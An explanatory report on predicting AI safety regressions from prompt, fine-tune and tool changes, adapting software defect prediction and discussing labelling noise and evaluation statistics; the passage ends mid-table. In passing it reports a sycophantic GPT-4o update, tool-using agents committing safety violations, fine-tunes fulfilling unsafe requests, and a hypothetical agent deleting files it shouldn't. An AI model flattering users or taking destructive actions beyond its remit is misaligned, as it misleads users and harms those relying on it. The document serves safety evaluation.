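# Predicting safety regressions from changes to prompts, fine-tunes and agent tools

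## Predicting bad changes, from software commits to AI systems

A safety regression is an increase in a defined kind of misbehaviour, such as helping with harmful requests, caused by a change to an AI system. Developers constantly reword a model's instructions, train it further on new data or give it new tools, and most of these changes do no harm. Predicting which few will do harm, before they reach users, is a new problem with very little literature. Software engineering researchers have worked on a similar problem since 2000, trying to predict which edits to a program will introduce a bug.

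### Just-in-time defect prediction

Programmers keep the history of a program as a sequence of commits. Each commit records the lines added and deleted in one or more files, along with the author's name, the time and a short message about the purpose. Researchers call a commit defect-inducing if it introduces a fault that a later commit has to repair. Just-in-time defect prediction means estimating, when a programmer submits a commit, how likely it is to be defect-inducing.

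The method needs past commits, each labeled by whether it introduced a defect. Researchers usually get the labels from SZZ, an algorithm that traces the lines changed in a bug fix back to the commits that last touched them. They then describe each commit with numerical features, such as how many lines and files it touched. A classifier, often logistic regression, fits weights to these features so that commits resembling those that introduced defects score high. It then estimates the probability that a new commit introduces a defect, and the team either reviews every commit above a threshold or reviews commits in order, starting with the highest probability.

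Mockus and Weiss started this line of work in 2000 with a single system, the 5ESS telephone switch. They estimated the risk of whole modification requests, each of which could bundle many smaller changes, from measures such as the number of subsystems and files involved. The modern form dates from 2013, when Kamei, Shihab and colleagues scored individual changes in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*. The study covered more than 250,000 changes from six open-source projects, including Mozilla and PostgreSQL, and five commercial ones. Earlier tools had mostly pointed to fault-prone files or packages, often long after the author of the faulty edit had forgotten the reasoning behind it, whereas a warning at submission reaches the author while they still remember it.

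On average, the models of Kamei and colleagues flagged 64% of the defect-inducing changes, and 34% of the changes they flagged were defect-inducing. They classified 68% of all changes correctly, which is poor in one sense, because only about 20% of changes in the open-source projects were defect-inducing, so a rule that never flagged anything would have been right about 80% of the time there. The method looks better when judged by daily workload. An average open-source project received 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 were defect-inducing. The model would flag 3.4 changes a day, 1.3 correctly and 2.1 wrongly, so developers would double-check about two harmless changes a day.

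Kamei and colleagues used the number of lines a change modified to measure the effort of inspecting it, and asked how many defect-inducing changes a team could find with 20% of the effort needed to inspect every change. If the team started with the changes that had the highest predicted probability of introducing a defect, it would find only 5% of the defect-inducing changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones. Picking changes at random would find 20%. Large changes tend to look risky, and inspecting a few of them uses up the available effort. A second model, which ranked changes by predicted defects per modified line, found 28% and 43% respectively, or 35% on average. The 35% is the study's most famous number, and it comes from ranking changes by risk per unit of effort. In *Project Evolution-aware Prompting of LLMs*, accepted by its journal in December 2025, Yeo, Lee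 and colleagues still cite it as a main attraction of the technique, but they attach it to the riskiest 20% of changes rather than to 20% of the inspection effort.

The field is still active. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) traces its development from hand-made features to neural networks that read the code and the commit message, and then to language models pre-trained on code. It isn't clear how much the added complexity has improved predictions. The paper cites a 2021 result by Zeng and colleagues in which a simple model with a single feature, the amount of code changed, matched much more complex ones.

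### Safety regressions and three kinds of change

For AI systems, the aim is to predict safety regressions instead of bugs. Someone has to decide beforehand which misbehaviour counts as a regression and how to measure it. They also have to compare the changed system with the version just before the change, because otherwise every edit to a system that already misbehaved would seem to have caused a regression. The three kinds of change are changes to prompts, fine-tunes and agent tools.

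A prompt change edits the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. In July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, unexpectedly reactivated a set of deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours and the team apologised for the results, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The team had edited upstream code, so a log that covered only the prompt file might not have recorded the change.

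A fine-tune trains an existing model further on new data or feedback. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with a mix of training signals that included users' ratings, and the model became sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* attributes this to the new signals weakening the main one, which had held sycophancy in check.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending email. Its tool configuration is the set of tools it can call, with their descriptions, permissions and approval rules. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models with and without tools. The text-only versions committed no operational violations, while the versions with tools had violation rates of up to 85%. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a similar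 pattern in models that handle images, which refused harmful requests less often on three safety benchmarks when they used tools. One suggested reason is that tool output accumulates in the conversation until the original request no longer stands out. Both papers compare having tools with having none, a much bigger change than most teams make in a normal week, so they show that tool changes can affect safety but not how often they do.

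### Why predict when a team can test

A hypothetical team makes 2,000 changes a year to its prompts, fine-tunes and tools, or about eight every working day. Forty of them, or 2%, cause a safety regression. This base rate is assumed, because nobody has published a measured one for changes of this kind. The team could in principle skip prediction and run a broad safety evaluation on every change.

The first obstacle is the work needed to test every change. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where an application built on a language model can change: the model, the prompts, the sampling settings, the surrounding code, and the tools and filters. A change to any of them can alter the application's behaviour, so developers need to rerun the test suite. Fine-tunes take even more work because developers have to train the model before anybody can test it. *Alignment Forecasting*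 (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its main reason for forecasting. The number of changes is also growing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that rewrite their own memory, tool definitions and workflows as they work, so changes can occur without a developer submitting them.

Testing also misses regressions. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, that capped most final answers at 100 words and the text between tool calls at 25. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. Two other changes had hurt quality during the same weeks. Each change affected different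 users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. These changes affected quality rather than safety, but testing also missed the problem with OpenAI's sycophantic update, which generally looked good in offline evaluations and in trials with a small number of users.

These cases also give reasons to doubt prediction, since an instruction to be brief doesn't look dangerous and a predictor might well have passed it. Anthropic concluded that it should test more, and promised a broad suite of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. But it also promised extra evaluations, a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that could trade off against intelligence. Someone has to predict which changes those are. A trained predictor would give each change a numerical score, which the team could use to decide where to run its most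 expensive tests.

### Where the analogy with commits holds and where it strains

The way software teams record changes carries over well to AI systems. Both software and AI teams make separate, dated changes, most of them harmless, and cannot examine every one in full. Both often learn only later that a change caused harm. An early warning is equally useful to both because whoever made the change still remembers the reasons for it.

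In ordinary software, a failed test normally means a fault. Muse and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when a language model is part of the system, because its outputs are probabilistic and a new version can do better overall while failing cases that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies these cases, where a right answer turns wrong after an update that may be a clear improvement on average. One bad answer after a change is therefore weak evidence against the change.

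Kamei and colleagues define a defect as a static fault in source code, which is either present or absent. A safety regression may instead be a rise in the rate of misbehaviour, for example from 1% of conversations to 2%. A tester who samples 200 conversations from the worse version should expect four failures, but will see two or fewer nearly a quarter of the time, and the old version would average two. Somebody must also decide how big a rise counts as a regression. In their work on fine-tunes, Chen and colleagues require the rise to be statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning produces in the same model. The software study gave every defect equal weight regardless of severity, which would be hard to defend when one regression makes an agent slightly too agreeable and another makes it delete customer data.

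SZZ can assign blame mechanically because a bug fix identifies particular lines. Prompts provide no such record. Anthropic found the damaging instruction in its prompt by removing lines and rerunning the evaluations, and concluded that the instruction had caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. With a fine-tune, there may be no line to remove, only a thousand training examples and a change in the model's weights.

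A single change to an AI system can also affect every conversation, because a system prompt precedes all of them and a new tool may matter even in those that never use it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that much of the change in refusal behaviour appears once a tool is available, before anyone instructs the model to use it. Software has a milder version of this problem. Hesamolhokama and colleagues give the example of a commit that only moves a file to another package but breaks a second file that still refers to the old location. In that case the program fails to build and the compiler reports where, whereas a developer who edits a prompt gets no such report.

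### Scoring a predictor on 2,000 changes

Accuracy is a poor measure of a predictor when harm is rare. In the invented team's year, a predictor that labels every change "safe" is right on 1,960 of the 2,000 changes, an accuracy of 98%, but finds none of the 40 regressions.

Suppose another predictor flags 200 changes, and 24 of them are harmful. Its recall, the share of harmful changes that it flags, is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Its precision, the share of flagged changes that are harmful, is 24 out of 200, or 12%. Its accuracy is lower, at 90.4%, because it makes 176 false alarms and misses 16 regressions, but few teams would prefer the predictor that labels every change safe.

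| Predictor | Changes flagged | Regressions caught | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 0 | 0 of 40 | 98% | 0% | undefined |
| Invented predictor | 200 | 24 of 40 | 90.4% | 60% | 12% |
| Average accuracy and recall from Kamei and colleagues | about 650 | about 26 of 40 | 68% | 64% | about 4% |

The bottom row applies the software averages to a base rate of 2%. Precision drops from 34% to about 4%, or one real regression in every 25 alarms. This calculation relies on an analogy with software and is not a forecast of how an AI predictor would perform. However, precision was also very low in one of the commercial projects, where only 2.5% of changes introduced defects.

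Recall and precision both depend on where the team sets its threshold. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the ranking across all thresholds. It is the chance that a predictor ranks a random harmful change above a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For a predictor that can only flag or not flag, AUROC is the average of the share of harmful changes it flags and the share of harmless changes it leaves alone. The team's predictor flags 24 of 40 harmful changes (60%) and leaves alone 1,784 of 1,960 harmless ones (91%), so its AUROC is 0.76. In software, Hesamolhokama and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.809 across eleven projects, the best of the seven methods they compared. The team can't estimate how many false alarms to expect from either number alone, because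 AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate.

Many decisions need calibrated probabilities, meaning predicted probabilities that match observed frequencies. Among changes given a 12% probability of harm, about 12% should prove harmful. The invented predictor is calibrated if it gives its 200 flagged changes a probability of 12% and the other 1,800 a probability of 0.9%, because 24 of the first group and 16 of the second are harmful.

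The Brier score rewards good ranking and good calibration together. It is the mean squared gap between prediction and outcome,

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for change i, yᵢ is 1 if the change caused a regression and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of changes. Lower is better. The calibrated predictor scores 0.0185. Giving every change the same 2% scores 0.0196, so catching 60% of the regressions improves the Brier score by only about a thousandth. Now let the predictor put out 60% and 5% in place of 12% and 0.9%. The ranking is the same and AUROC stays at 0.76, but the Brier score rises to 0.043, more than twice as bad as giving every change 2%. With harm this rare, a Brier score says little unless the score for the constant guess stands next to it.

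### How much direct evidence exists

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a predictor on a log of prompt and tool changes with recorded safety outcomes. The closest work covers only parts of this task, some more thoroughly than others.

Fine-tunes have the most evidence. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 5,000 forecasting questions about whether a given fine-tune would worsen a given failure, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Their best method reaches an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134 on models and datasets it had not seen. About 22% of the test cases are positive, so the method does better than a constant guess of 22%, which would have a Brier score of about 0.17. But the outcomes come from multiple-choice questions rather than open conversation, and many of the datasets contain flaws that the researchers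 planted, so a product team's base rate is probably far lower.

The closest work on prompts predicts losses of competence rather than safety. The CASPER system of Muse and colleagues sorts the tests for a program-repairing agent into groups, runs a few from each group on the changed system, and ranks the groups by how likely the agent's performance on them is to have got worse. Its ranking beats a random ordering. However, it ranks tests within a single change, whereas a just-in-time predictor would rank the changes themselves. Sheng and Lu tried to predict which individual answers would go wrong after a model update, in multiple-choice questions, mathematics and coding, and found no signal that worked best across tasks or across updates. This is some reason to doubt that one set of features will work for every kind of AI change.

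Changes to tool configurations can be checked against rules, but there is no trained predictor for them. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) describes a tool that compares two versions of an agent's setup and flags new destructive tools, greater autonomy, wider credentials or disabled logging. The rules are sensible, but they don't give a probability of harm. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, estimate the harm of a proposed change to an agent from its existing logs and some targeted reruns, without a history of labelled changes. The case for learning from past changes to prompts and tools therefore still rests on the analogy with software commits. A team that wants to try it has to build its own log of past changes and record whether each one caused a regression.

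## Deciding which change caused a regression

A predictor learns from past changes labeled as harmful or harmless, and those labels can be wrong. Software researchers have long worried about this because most of them rely on the same algorithm, SZZ, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. SZZ needs lines of code to trace, so teams with AI systems have to connect regressions to changes another way. They usually run different versions of the system many times and compare the results, and chance produces many of the wrong labels.

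### How SZZ traces a bug to a commit

Suppose an online shop promises 10% off orders of 100 euros or more. The programmer who writes the discount rule makes a mistake, so orders of exactly 100 euros get no discount. A customer reports the bug on 10 May. The table lists the shop's commits and the labels that the original version of SZZ would give them.

| Commit | Date | What the programmer did | Introduced a fault? | SZZ label |
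|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | Wrote the discount rule with `total > 100` | Yes | Harmless |
| 2 | 10 March | Added a thank-you line to the receipt | No | Defect-inducing |
| 3 | 17 March | Added gift cards, without checking whether a card has expired | Yes | Harmless |
| 4 | 2 April | Renamed `total` to `order_total` | No | Defect-inducing |
| 5 | 12 May | Fixed the discount by changing `>` to `>=`, and reworded the thank-you line | No | Harmless |
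| 6 | 20 May | Fixed the gift cards by adding an expiry check | No | Harmless |

*The impact of changes mislabeled by SZZ on just-in-time defect prediction* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2019) divides the SZZ algorithm into four steps. SZZ first looks for commits whose message mentions a bug number from the issue tracker, and finds commit 5. It then takes the existing lines that commit 5 altered, which are the discount condition and the thank-you line. Next it looks up which commit last touched each line, and finds commit 4 for the condition and commit 2 for the thank-you line. Finally, it discards any commit made after the customer's report, since that commit can't have introduced a bug that had already been reported. Commits 2 and 4 were both made before 10 May, so SZZ labels both defect-inducing.

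Both labels are wrong. Commit 4 is a refactoring, an edit that reorganises code without changing what it does, and it hides commit 1, where the fault began. Re-indenting the line would have hidden it too. Commit 2 gets its label because commit 5 is tangled, meaning that the programmer mixed the fix with an unrelated edit. The gift card fault is a fault of omission. Commit 6 adds the missing check without altering an existing line, so SZZ has no line to trace and commit 3 stays labelled harmless.

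Later variants avoid some of these errors. AG-SZZ skips blank lines, comments and formatting changes. MA-SZZ also skips commits that only copy or merge branches, and RA-SZZ adds a tool that recognises refactorings. In the shop's repository, RA-SZZ would skip commit 4 and correctly identify commit 1, but it would still label commit 2 defect-inducing and miss commit 3.

### How often SZZ is wrong

To check SZZ, researchers need to know which commit introduced each bug, and outsiders reading unfamiliar code can easily get this wrong. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) relied on the programmers instead. The team searched 19.6 million GitHub commits for messages in which somebody fixing a bug named the commit that had introduced it. Two researchers read each of the 3,585 candidates and kept the 1,930 they both accepted.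 The team then ran nine versions of SZZ on the 1,115 fixes written in eight common programming languages.

The original algorithm found 69% of the commits that the programmers had named, but only 39% of its picks were correct. A variant that keeps only the most recent candidate found 57% of the named commits, and 66% of its picks were correct. Discarding commits made after the bug report raised that second figure to 73%. The refactoring-aware variant works only on Java, so it was tested on just 80 fixes, and only 35% of its picks were correct. This surprised Rosa and colleagues, because the variant's extra steps are meant to remove false positives.

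Real use is harder than this test, because Rosa and colleagues told each program which commits were bug fixes. In *Issues with SZZ* (2019), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues checked, partly by hand, how well SZZ identifies bug fixes in 38 Apache projects. It missed about a fifth of the real bug fixes, and only about half of the commits it identified as bug fixes were correct. Some of these errors occur because SZZ looks for bare numbers in commit messages. A developer of Apache Nutch once created a test issue with the number 1, so any commit by that developer whose message contains a 1 may count as a bug fix. People also file requests for new features as bugs. For every 100 issues that were correctly marked as bugs, Herbold and colleagues found 74 that were wrongly marked as bugs.

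Two papers address refactorings and tangled commits. In *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing*, Niu, Shao and colleagues (2025) separated pure refactorings from edits that also change behaviour, and tracked knock-on edits such as updating every call to a renamed function. With this method they corrected the labels of 355 commits in a standard dataset. In *Detecting the Root Cause Code Lines in Bug-Fixing Commits*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to rank the deleted lines in a fix by how likely each was to be the root cause. On 675 fixes, it improved recall for the top-ranked line by about 4% over the best earlier method. It still needs a deleted line, so it would not help with the gift cards.

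### What wrong labels do to a predictor

In *The Impact of Mislabelling on the Performance and Interpretation of Defect Prediction* (2015), Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues trained predictors of faulty files on 22 releases of two Apache projects, first using issue reports as originally filed and then using a version that another research team had corrected by hand. Between 24% and 29% of the reports filed as defects described something else. The uncorrected labels hardly affected precision, but predictors trained on them typically reached only 56% to 68% of the recall achieved with clean labels. The errors followed a pattern, and the best predictor of whether a report was mislabelled was how often the same person had mislabelled reports before. When the researchers scattered the same number of errors at random, recall fell further than with the real errors.

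Fan and colleagues studied commits, which are closer to the changes an AI team would log. They labelled 126,526 changes from ten Apache projects with four versions of SZZ, trained predictors on each set of labels, and tested them against labels from RA-SZZ, which they took to be the cleanest. By that standard, 25% to 44% of the commits that the original SZZ labelled defect-inducing were harmless. Training on those labels caused no considerable drop in AUROC, but using the resulting predictors wasted 9% to 10% more inspection effort on harmless changes, because the original SZZ tends to mislabel large commits as defect-inducing. Kamei and colleagues also used the original SZZ, so the same mislabelling may have distorted their estimates of inspection effort.

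How reassuring this is depends on whether the RA-SZZ labels are right. RA-SZZ did poorly on Rosa and colleagues' 80 Java fixes, which is a reason to doubt the labels, although the sample is small and they tested a newer version. Niu and colleagues point out that the older version's detection tool recognises only 13 of more than 90 kinds of refactoring. If the training and test labels contain the same errors, comparing them won't reveal the damage.

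Herbold and colleagues found that wrong labels in the training data had no significant effect, while wrong labels in the test data could significantly alter the measured performance. In their example, 25 of 100 files are faulty, but 50 are labelled faulty. A predictor that flags every file then appears to have a precision of 50%, when its real precision is 25%. A team that can check only some of its labels by hand should therefore probably start with the test set.

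Niu and colleagues' corrections made no significant difference to four of the six predictors they tried. The other two improved, and both of those combine numerical features with the text of the code.

The most recent evidence, *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), compares ways of labelling commits that introduced vulnerabilities into OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. The study combined four methods of finding a vulnerability's fix with up to four methods of tracing the fix back to the commit that introduced the vulnerability, and trained 840 predictors on the resulting 28 datasets. The methods' results differed greatly. In OpenSSL, a strict rule-based search and a language model used the same vulnerability records but found only 16 of the same fixes, and each found more than a hundred that no other automated method did.

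The most reliable predictors were trained on fixes identified by hand and traced back with a variant of SZZ designed for vulnerabilities. This combination was significantly better than 11 of 15 alternatives at classifying and ranking commits, but the differences were small and all the predictors were weak. On a correlation scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictors trained on hand-identified fixes averaged 0.047, and those trained on fixes found by a loose keyword search averaged 0.036. The OpenSSL test labels also came from the vulnerability-specific variant of SZZ, which may have favoured predictors trained on the same kind of labels.

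In Linux, programmers often name the commit that they are repairing, so Tran and colleagues could compare these references with SZZ as training labels. The references had an average score of 0.025, no better than the original SZZ's 0.027. This may be because they provided too few examples. For the hand-identified fixes, the references gave 156 harmful commits to learn from, while the dataset that added SZZ's candidates had 316. Across these studies, predictors still work with a fair number of wrong labels as long as they have enough examples. An AI team may have too few examples and a higher rate of wrong labels.

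### Finding the cause in an AI system

When an AI system starts to misbehave, there is usually no bug fix for SZZ to trace. The most direct replacement is to run the versions from just before and just after a change on the same tasks and count the misbehaviour in each. This works for prompts, fine-tunes and tools, but it requires the team to rebuild old versions exactly, which may be impossible if a supplier has withdrawn the underlying model.

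A team can also revert a change, removing it from the current system while keeping everything added later. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose one edit tells an agent to finish its work without asking questions, and a later one lets it delete files. Neither does harm alone, but together they lead the agent to delete things it shouldn't. Comparing successive versions identifies the permission to delete files as the cause, because misbehaviour rose when the team added it. Reverting either edit fixes the problem, so that method identifies both as causes. A team should choose one rule before it starts labelling, or the same kind of change will get different labels depending on who investigated it.

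Sometimes a team knows only that the current version misbehaves and that a version from two months ago didn't. It can then bisect by testing the version halfway between the two, keeping the half in which the misbehavior starts, and repeating. With 64 changes, this takes six tests. Bisecting assumes that one change is responsible and that the misbehavior persists in every later version.

Removing a prompt's lines one at a time and rerunning the tests is the closest thing to tracing a regression to a particular line. A prompt of 30 lines needs 30 altered versions, and testing every pair of lines would need another 435. Single removals can miss the cause if two lines each produce the same bad behaviour, since one of them always remains. They also measure what a line does in the current prompt, which may differ from what it did when somebody added it. The equivalent for a fine-tune is to leave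 out part of the training data and train again, which takes far more compute.

### Claude Code and GPT-4o

Anthropic's account of the problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 follows three changes from release to diagnosis. The changes reduced quality, not safety, but the cause of a safety regression would have been about as hard to find.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Long thinking had sometimes made the program appear frozen, and internal tests suggested that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence for much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

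On 26 March engineers released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. It seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after release.

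The instruction to keep answers short went live on 16 April, together with a new model, Opus 4.7, and lasted four days. The other two problems, which had overlapped for 12 days, were over by then. Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March. At first it struggled to tell them from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems.

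The line-by-line test later linked a 3% drop on one evaluation to the brevity instruction. The drop appeared on both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, so the new model alone was unlikely to be responsible. Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 3%, and when a team runs many evaluations, one may well fall by chance. This evidence may be enough to justify withdrawing an instruction that is easy to replace, but a label in a training set needs more support.

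These changes would be awkward to log. Clearing old reasoning was an ordinary coding mistake with an ordinary fix, so SZZ might well have traced it. Lowering the reasoning effort was a deliberate trade-off, and its label depends on how much quality the company was willing to give up. An engineer who filled in the log on 18 April would have recorded the brevity instruction as harmless.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 changed the model's behaviour rather than its competence, making it more sycophantic. OpenAI began to roll the update back three days later. It said that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that no evaluation before release specifically tracked sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including ones that drew on users' ratings, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was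 that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Restoring the old model showed that the update as a whole was at fault, but not which change mattered. A predictor would need to know that to judge the next update.

### When training twice gives different results

Unlike a prompt edit, a fine-tune varies with random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the seed affects safety scores. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless sets of questions and answers, repeating each training run with five seeds. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled.

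Fine-tuning made both models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase depended on details most developers would consider trivial. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Testing the same model again also gave different scores. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, increased Llama's average score but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

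A bigger test can establish whether a particular model is worse than the version before it, but not whether the new training data made it worse, because another seed might have given a different result. To establish the cause, a team has to train several models on the old data and several on the new. This matters for prediction because a predictor works from the data before training, when the outcome of the random choices is still unknown. Chen and colleagues address the same problem by requiring a rise larger than harmless fine-tuning produces.

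As a control, Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which kept the training process the same but added little new content. Harmfulness was much lower than after fine-tuning on the human-written answers, which suggests that the new content caused most of the harm, rather than the training process itself. Their models were small and fulfilled most of the unsafe requests after fine-tuning, so the size of the seed effect may be quite different in a large model that rarely fulfills such requests.

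### How many runs a label needs

Chance matters even when a team compares two fixed versions. Take the invented team with 2,000 changes a year, 40 of them harmful, and suppose that each harmful change raises the rate of misbehaviour from 1.0% to 1.5% of runs. The team uses a one-sided 5% test, which means that a harmless change has a 5% chance of looking harmful. It also wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real regression. The number of runs it needs for each version is

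n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.010, p₂ is 0.015, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. The answer is about 6,100. Testing all 2,000 changes this way, with fresh runs of both versions each time, would take more than 24 million runs a year.

Even then, most of the regression labels would be wrong. The team would detect 80% of the 40 harmful changes, or 32, but it would also get false alarms on 5% of the 1,960 harmless ones, or 98. Only about a quarter of the 130 changes labelled as regressions would be harmful. Counting the eight regressions it missed, the team would have 106 wrong labels, compared with 40 if it had labelled every change harmless without testing.

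The software studies offer little comfort here. Fan and colleagues' predictors coped when up to 44% of the defect-inducing labels were wrong, whereas here the figure is 75%. In one way the AI team's errors are easier to live with, because false alarms due to chance don't favour any particular kind of change. If p is the true probability that a change is harmful, the probability that it gets a regression label is

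q = 0.05 + 0.75p.

A higher p always gives a higher q, so with unlimited data a predictor could still learn to rank changes correctly. The team could also recover p from q if it knew its error rates.

With one year of data, noise hides most of the real differences. The invented predictor caught 24 of the 40 regressions by flagging 200 changes, and a flagged change was more than 13 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one. In the team's log, however, about 28 of the 200 flagged changes would carry a regression label, compared with 102 of the other 1,800, so a flagged change would look only two and a half times as risky as the rest.

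Bisecting can also identify the wrong change. A search through 64 changes takes six steps, and the chance of getting all six right would be between 26% and 74%, depending on where the harmful change was.

### When an AI model does the grading

The calculation so far assumes that every run is correctly labelled as containing misbehaviour or not. Nobody can read millions of runs, so teams usually have another model grade them. Fraser and colleagues used a version of Mistral-7B that their benchmark's creators had trained for grading. In the original tests, its agreement with human graders was 81% by Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. That is good agreement, but kappa doesn't show how often the grader misses harm or raises a false alarm, and these errors have very different effects when misbehaviour is rare.

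Suppose a grader catches 90% of real misbehaviour and wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs. When the true rate is 1.0%, the grader reports about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the runs it flags are harmless. When the true rate is 1.5%, it reports about 3.3%. The measured gap is slightly smaller than the true gap and the noise is much larger, so the team now needs about 19,200 runs per version instead of 6,100. With only 6,100 runs, power falls from 80% to about 40%. The team would find 16 real regressions alongside the same 98 false alarms, so only one regression label in seven would be right.

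A change can also affect the grader directly. If a new prompt makes answers longer or blunter, the grader might mark 2.5% of harmless runs as harmful, up from 2%. The reported rate would then rise by about half a percentage point even though the system's behaviour was no more harmful, and extra runs would only make the false result look more certain. The best protection is to have people read the runs the grader marks. At a true rate of 1.0%, the grader would mark about 176 of 6,100 runs, which would take a day or two to read. If the readers removed all the false alarms, about 6,800 runs per version would again be enough.

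### Confirmation runs and minimum effects

Retesting suspicious changes is the least compute-intensive way to improve the labels. With error-free grading, the team could repeat the comparison for its 130 apparent regressions, using fresh runs of both versions. About 5 of the 98 false alarms and 26 of the 32 real regressions would show up again, so about 84% of the remaining regression labels would be correct. This would take 1.6 million extra runs, adding 6.5% to the first round's total. However, 14 of the year's 40 regressions would then be logged as harmless.

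Alternatively, the team could use a stricter test from the start. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the same 80% power, they would catch 32 real regressions and get only about two false alarms. But they would need about 15,300 runs per version for every change, two and a half times as many. Testing twice takes far fewer runs, so it is the better choice unless missing another six regressions would do serious harm.

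A team can also set a minimum effect size and ignore any rise below it. In the first round, a measured rise of about 0.3 percentage points would be enough to count as a regression. If the team required 0.5 points, it would get only about five false alarms but miss half of the regressions, because their true effect is exactly 0.5 points and about half of the measurements would fall below that. It would still catch nearly every change that raised misbehaviour from 1% to 2%. The minimum should therefore be well below the smallest rise the team is determined to catch.

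Whichever rule the team chooses, it should record the measured rise and its margin of error alongside the yes-or-no label. A rise from 60 bad runs to 85 and a rise from 60 to 200 would both count as regressions, but the second label is far more certain, and a predictor can give it more weight.

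## Describing a change to a prompt or a tool setup

Once a team has labelled its past changes, it has to describe each one in numbers that a predictor can use. The team must be able to compute these numbers when someone submits a change, before anyone knows whether it does harm. Software researchers have largely settled on a standard set of features for commits, and most of these features have obvious counterparts in prompts and tool configurations. The size of a change is a good predictor on its own in software, but it may be misleading for AI systems.

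### The standard features of a commit

Kamei and colleagues described each commit with 14 features in five groups, and most later studies use the same features or a close variant.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Size | Lines added; lines deleted; length of the changed files before the commit |
| Diffusion | Number of subsystems changed; number of directories; number of files; entropy |
| Purpose | Whether the commit fixes a defect |
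| History | Number of developers who changed the same files before; average time since the files last changed; number of distinct earlier changes to them |
| Author experience | Number of the author's earlier commits; the same count with recent commits weighted more heavily; the author's earlier commits to the same subsystem |

A large commit gives its author more chances to make a mistake, and one that changes many files requires understanding more of the program. Bug fixes count as risky because faulty code is often hard to follow, so a repair can easily add a new fault.

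Entropy measures how evenly a commit spreads its edits across files:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of the commit's changed lines that fall in file k. A commit that changes 20 lines in one file and 10 in each of two others has shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so its entropy is 1.5. If all 40 lines were in one file, the entropy would be 0. Researchers sometimes divide H by log₂ n, its maximum for n files, so that they can compare commits with different numbers of files.

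### One feature against deep networks

Researchers later tried to improve on these features by training neural networks on the code itself. In 2021, Zeng and colleagues rivalled those networks with LApredict, a logistic regression that uses only the number of added lines. Hesamolhokama and colleagues have since rerun LApredict and five other methods alongside their own, KG-Commit, on 78,206 commits from 11 Apache projects. About 29% of the commits introduced defects. Each method scored the commits in date order and received a commit's label only after 50 more commits had arrived.

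| Method | Information used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Twelve standard features | 0.716 |
| DeepJIT | Commit message and changed code, read by a neural network | 0.720 |
| LApredict | Number of added lines | 0.750 |
| Gradient boosting | Twelve standard features | 0.768 |
| Random forest | Twelve standard features | 0.774 |
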